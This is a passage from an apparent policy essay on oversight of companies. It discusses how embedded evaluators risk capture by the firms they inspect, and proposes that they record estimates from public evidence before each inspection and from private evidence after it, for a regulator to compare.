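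Even evaluators who are independent of a company's management may come to share its staff's assumptions after working beside them for years, much as honest officials can come to favor the industries they regulate. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce that risk, but they would lose some of the familiarity that makes them useful.

Permanent evaluators could routinely make the comparison described at the start of this section. They could record their estimates from public evidence alone before each inspection, revise them after seeing the private evidence, and send both versions to the regulator. After several inspections at several companies, the regulator would know which subjects had the most misleading public disclosures and whether the private evidence was usually worse.
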